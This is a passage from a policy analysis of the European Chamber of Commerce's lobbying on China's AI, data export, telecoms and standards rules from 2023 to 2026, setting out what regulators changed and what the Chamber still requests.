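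The definition of sensitive personal information could matter to AI providers even if they never send data abroad. Under TC260's May draft, a provider needs separate consent from each person before training on such information, so a narrower definition would reduce the number of consents it has to collect. The summary does not make this connection and discusses the term only as part of general digital and cyber regulation.

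The summary also counts separate IT systems among the "defensive" investments companies now make in China. It attributes them to regulatory requirements, a more direct link than the Chamber had drawn in its 2023 survey announcement. It puts the share of companies that had localised their data storage at 60 per cent, compared with nearly three quarters in the announcement. Both figures come from the 2023 survey, and the lower one probably leaves out companies that had localised only slightly. The Chamber did not repeat the question in 2024, so it is impossible to tell whether the share had grown. In the 2024 survey, 41 per cent of respondents reported some separation between their Chinese operations and headquarters over the previous two years.

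The Chamber was sceptical about how much officials learn from talking to companies. It wrote that government and industry were meeting more often, but that many of these meetings produced nothing and companies often had to submit their speaking points for vetting beforehand. The day after the paper came out, a CNBC reporter asked the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) about the paper's warnings on profits and investment. Answering for the ministry, He Yongqian acknowledged that the Chamber had raised "a range of concerns and suggestions", according to MOFCOM, and then talked about how foreign companies in China were doing. Written comments on a draft standard get less attention than a position paper, but they go to the committee that will revise the draft.

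## What Chinese regulators changed, and what the Chamber still asks

Between late 2023 and December 2026, Chinese regulators relaxed the rules on data exports, opened more telecoms licences to foreign companies in pilot areas, and created a shorter filing route for some AI services. All three changes moved toward what the European Chamber had asked for in 2023, but no regulator is known to have credited the Chamber for them, and many other companies wanted the same things. From the outside, access to the standards committees appears to have changed little. Over the same period, AI providers took on new labelling duties and became liable to much higher fines.

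### Data exports

The CAC published a draft relaxing the data export rules on 28 September 2023, eight days after the Chamber launched its 2023/2024 Position Paper. That was too soon for the paper to have caused the draft. In August, the State Council had already promised easier data transfers for qualifying foreign companies as part of its 24 measures to attract investment.

The Chamber sent its comments on 15 October, the last day of the consultation. It welcomed the "signal to relax" and the clearer guidance on which transfers need a data export assessment or a standard contract. It also asked the legislators to expand and clarify some details, but its public notice does not list them.

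The final rules took effect on 22 March 2024. For a company that does not operate critical infrastructure, they compare with the earlier texts as follows:

| Subject | Rules in force in 2023 | September 2023 draft | March 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure needed | No exemption for small volumes | Fewer than 10,000 people expected in a year | Fewer than 100,000 people since 1 January, no sensitive data |
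| Standard contract or certification | Anything below the assessment thresholds | 10,000 to 1 million people | 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 |
| Data export assessment | Company handles data on over 1 million people, or has exported data on over 100,000 (sensitive data: 10,000) since 1 January of the previous year | Over 1 million people | Over 1 million people, or sensitive data on over 10,000 |
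| Important data | Company must identify it | Assessment only if a regulator has notified the company or published the category | Same as the draft |
| Employees' data | Counts towards the thresholds | Exempt if needed for managing staff | Exempt if needed for managing staff |

The final text is less strict than the draft for ordinary personal data and stricter for sensitive data, which had no separate threshold in the draft. Companies also now count the data they have exported since January, instead of forecasting a year's transfers as the draft required. This removed an uncertainty that the Chamber may well have raised, though any lawyer who read the draft would have raised it too.

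The new rules address much of what the cybersecurity group complained about in 2023. A retailer with a million loyalty-card holders can now send a few ordinary customer records abroad without any procedure. A manufacturer can send 11,000 employees' bank details to head office for payroll without an assessment, provided it can show that the transfer is "necessary" to manage its staff. The group had worried about the word "necessary", which is still open to interpretation.

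The group had asked for a narrow definition of important data. These rules do not provide one, but they include a change that is nearly as useful: a company no longer has to request an assessment for data that no regulator has identified as important. The Chamber did not secure a free choice for companies between the three procedures. Large transfers still need the assessment, and the CAC's detailed rules on certification took effect only in January 2026.

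In August 2024, the EU and China also began regular talks on the difficulties European companies face in sending non-personal data out of China. The Chamber had lobbied both sides on data exports, so its members' complaints probably informed the talks, but that does not make the talks a reply to the Chamber.

The relaxation removes most of the problem for the pump maker whose staff use a language model on a European server, because the names and work e-mail addresses in their prompts will rarely reach the threshold of 100,000 people. But the exemption for managing staff may not cover translating manuals, and even a small amount of sensitive data is not exempt. If one employee pastes a colleague's medical certificate into the tool, the company may need a standard contract for that transfer. A filter that blocks such prompts would be cheaper than a second IT system.

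### A shorter filing for rented models

AI providers still have no single contact point like the one the cybersecurity group had asked for, but the CAC did make it less burdensome to complete one of their procedures, filing a generative AI service.

A company that builds its service on a model someone else has already filed, for example by calling it through a programming interface, can now register with the provincial branch of the CAC instead of making a full filing. The company must display the underlying model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted a total of 302 generative AI services for full filing, and its local branches had registered 105 applications that year.

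The shorter route helps companies typical of the Chamber's membership. A European manufacturer is much more likely to rent a Chinese model for its customer-service chatbot than to train its own, and it would be odd to make it prove the safety of training data it has never seen. The route does not help if the manufacturer wants to use its head office's own model, which nobody has filed in China. Companies that use the route must also still complete the algorithm filing.

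This change went in the direction the Chamber had requested, although the Chamber had never asked for it in those terms. Rather than responding to lobbying, the CAC more likely saw little point in examining the same model repeatedly when it had hundreds of nearly identical applications to process.

### Telecoms licences in four places

In April 2024, the MIIT announced a pilot that removed the limits on foreign ownership for several value-added telecoms licences. It covered Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, though in some of these places it applied only to particular zones. The company and its equipment had to be in the same pilot area.

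Of the licences the ICT group had asked for, the pilot opened online data processing and the data centre category, which includes much of cloud computing. It only partly opened information services. A foreign company could run a platform that publishes or delivers information, but not a search engine, online community or messaging service. News, online publishing and audiovisual content also stayed closed.

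This matters for AI because a chatbot does not clearly fit any of these categories. A wholly foreign-owned company in Shanghai could get the licence if the MIIT treats its chatbot as a way of publishing information, but the old limit applies if the ministry treats it as search or messaging. A company that only rents out computing power for AI has a much clearer case.

The MIIT approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies for the pilot in February 2025. The approvals were a concession on a request the Chamber had repeated for years, though 13 companies is a small number. Outside data exports, no other change matches a Chamber request as closely. The Ministry presented the pilot as part of China's general opening to foreign investment, not as an answer to the Chamber.

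### The standards after the consultation

TC260's three recommended standards on generative AI came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. One covers the service as a whole, another covers the security of training data, and the third covers data labelling. The Chamber had commented on the drafts of the last two in May 2024.

Nobody can establish whether those comments changed anything, because the Chamber has published only its complaint about "inconsistencies and unclear guidelines", without the clause numbers needed to match objections to amendments. Even a clause that became clearer would be weak evidence of the Chamber's influence, since Chinese developers had at least as much reason to ask for clarity and many more ways to be heard.

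All three standards remained voluntary, as the drafts had been. The six months between publication and entry into force give companies the time to adapt that the Chamber's standards group had asked for in 2023. Officials do not appear to have met the Chamber's main request, which was to stop testing companies against voluntary standards. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide, describes the standards as containing "the specific pass/fail thresholds your GenAI service must meet", though Tech Jacks is a consultancy and has an interest in making rules sound strict.

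In September 2025, TC260 published another document, on how generative AI services should respond to emergencies. It covers risks including AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). By May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions had counted 83 published AI standards and 30 more in preparation. Each may be clearer than the general wording of the Interim Measures, but a small legal department has to find out which ones apply.

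That growing list makes access to the committees more valuable. The Chamber could comment on the 2024 drafts because the consultation was open to everyone, but a committee seat would let its members argue before a draft exists. In its 24 measures of August 2023, the State Council promised foreign companies an equal part in writing standards. The ICT group counted two foreign-invested enterprises in TC260's cryptography group that year, and there is no public sign that many more have been admitted since.

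### What labelling adds

The CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, together with a mandatory standard, which SESEC called China's first on AI. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

Providers now need two kinds of label. An explicit label is visible or audible to people, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata and identifies the provider, so that a social media platform can detect it. Under the standard, the height of lettering on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay visible for at least two seconds.

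The labelling rules are clear, which the Chamber often asks for, but they also create more work. Providers must now include material about their labels in both the algorithm filing and the security assessment. The one relaxation lets a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

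Companies that use AI only internally can easily misread the labelling rules. Panpan Tang, writing in the Chamber's magazine EURObiz (2026), lists labelling among the duties of foreign companies that use AI tools. This duty applies only if the results leave the company, because the measures cover online services for the public and people who publish content through them. A marketing department that posts an AI-generated picture of a pump on a Chinese social network has to declare that it is AI-generated, but a maintenance report that never leaves the factory needs no such declaration.

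### Higher fines and the rules of 2026

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Xu (2025) explained the amendment to smaller European companies in *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability*. The law now has an article on AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. This article by itself requires nothing of a company with a chatbot.

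The new penalties matter more. The maximum fine for failing to stop the spread of unlawful content rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million in the most serious cases. The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for punishment, so dropping the April 2023 draft's small fines looks less generous than it did at the time. The amended law does allow lighter treatment for companies that correct a violation promptly. It also extends the authorities' power to act against organisations abroad, which used to cover attacks on critical infrastructure, to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.

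In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with their users. The draft would require a security assessment from any such service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other cases. Most of the Chamber's members do not sell artificial companions, but a similar threshold for ordinary chatbots would resolve the ambiguity in the phrase "social mobilisation capabilities".

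Other work in 2026 concerned ethics and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. According to SESEC (2026), the MIIT launched a pilot for AI ethics reviews, and TC260 published reference guidelines on ethics and safety. The guidelines are not binding. Ethics reviews can affect companies that offer nothing to the public. Since December 2023, anyone in China developing an algorithm able to mobilise public opinion has needed both an internal review and an outside expert review.

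At TC260's April meeting, participants also discussed a proposed standard on how AI agents process data and another on protecting AI users' personal information. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) described the agent standard as a move from static to "dynamic, penetrating governance". The personal information standard would cover what users type, from collection through model development to daily operation. Both were only proposals in April, the stage at which a company with a seat on the committee has the most influence.

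### The Position Papers of 2025 and 2026

The Chamber released its 2025/2026 Position Paper, with more than 1,100 recommendations, on 17 September 2025. The paper was aimed at China's next five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. The Chamber summed it up in five overall requests, including an "open and inclusive digital transition" (European Chamber, 2025).

In its own summary in EURObiz (2025), the Chamber complained that foreign companies are losing opportunities in software and digital solutions because guidelines on "autonomous and controllable" technology push both Chinese and foreign companies to avoid foreign products. The Chamber accepted that China may support its own industries within reasonable limits, but wanted commercial markets to be free of undue pressure to buy local. The summary includes no request to change the AI rules.

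The ICT group had made much the same complaint about "secure and controllable" technology in 2023. The preference for domestic technology limits what the telecoms pilot can achieve. A European company may obtain a cloud licence in Shanghai, file its model and pass the security assessment, and still find that a Chinese bank prefers a domestic model, however capable the European one is. For a company selling AI to Chinese businesses, that preference is probably a bigger obstacle than anything in the Interim Measures. A company that only wants to use AI in its own factory will notice it mainly when headquarters wants one system worldwide and Chinese customers ask for a local one.

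The 2026/2027 edition followed on 22 September 2026, with 1,096 recommendations in 33 papers. The Chamber told Caixin (2026) that the legal framework for foreign companies is now fairly complete on paper, but that how officials carry it out needs work. In 2023, its cybersecurity group was still asking for definitions and guidelines. The Chamber was speaking about business in general, not judging the AI rules, but its description fits them fairly well. The standards now set precise numbers, but a company still has to ask an official whether its chatbot can influence public opinion.

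The Chamber's magazine, EURObiz, has covered AI regulation mainly as a matter of compliance. Tang takes the three CAC rules as given and advises companies to tell employees what data an AI tool collects, keep sensitive data out of it where possible and anonymise the rest. Tang also calls explicit consent a fundamental requirement. That is stricter than the law, which lets employers process personal information without consent where they need it to manage staff. Articles in EURObiz do not necessarily express the Chamber's views, and Tang makes no request to the regulators.

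### How officials answered

Chinese officials have responded to the Chamber in public, but about trade rather than AI. In June 2026, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about planned EU trade restrictions and mentioned the Chamber's finding that 68 per cent of European companies were staying in China or expanding there. In *China urges EU to view China-EU trade ties*, Ma (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the companies' actions a strong rebuttal to "de-risking", the EU's policy of reducing its dependence on China.

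Yin and Chen (2026) covered the September paper for the same newspaper in *China's increasingly position in global value chains makes it ‘indispensable’*. They led with the Chamber's praise for Chinese supply chains and quoted Chinese academics who told Brussels to stop blaming China for Europe's industrial weaknesses. They mentioned AI as a field for cooperation but did not discuss the rules for it. When the Chamber publishes a thousand requests along with some flattering survey results, press coverage is likely to focus on the survey results.

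Public procurement offers a better example of influence. In October 2025, the Chamber commented on the final version of a government notice that defines which goods count as Chinese products in public tenders. The notice was broadly the same as the draft, but on its *Press Releases* page the Chamber noted several "meaningful reinforcements", some of them in line with its proposals. This is the Chamber's own account, and the overlap does not prove that its proposals led to the changes. The Chamber has not publicly reported a similar overlap with the final standards on generative AI.
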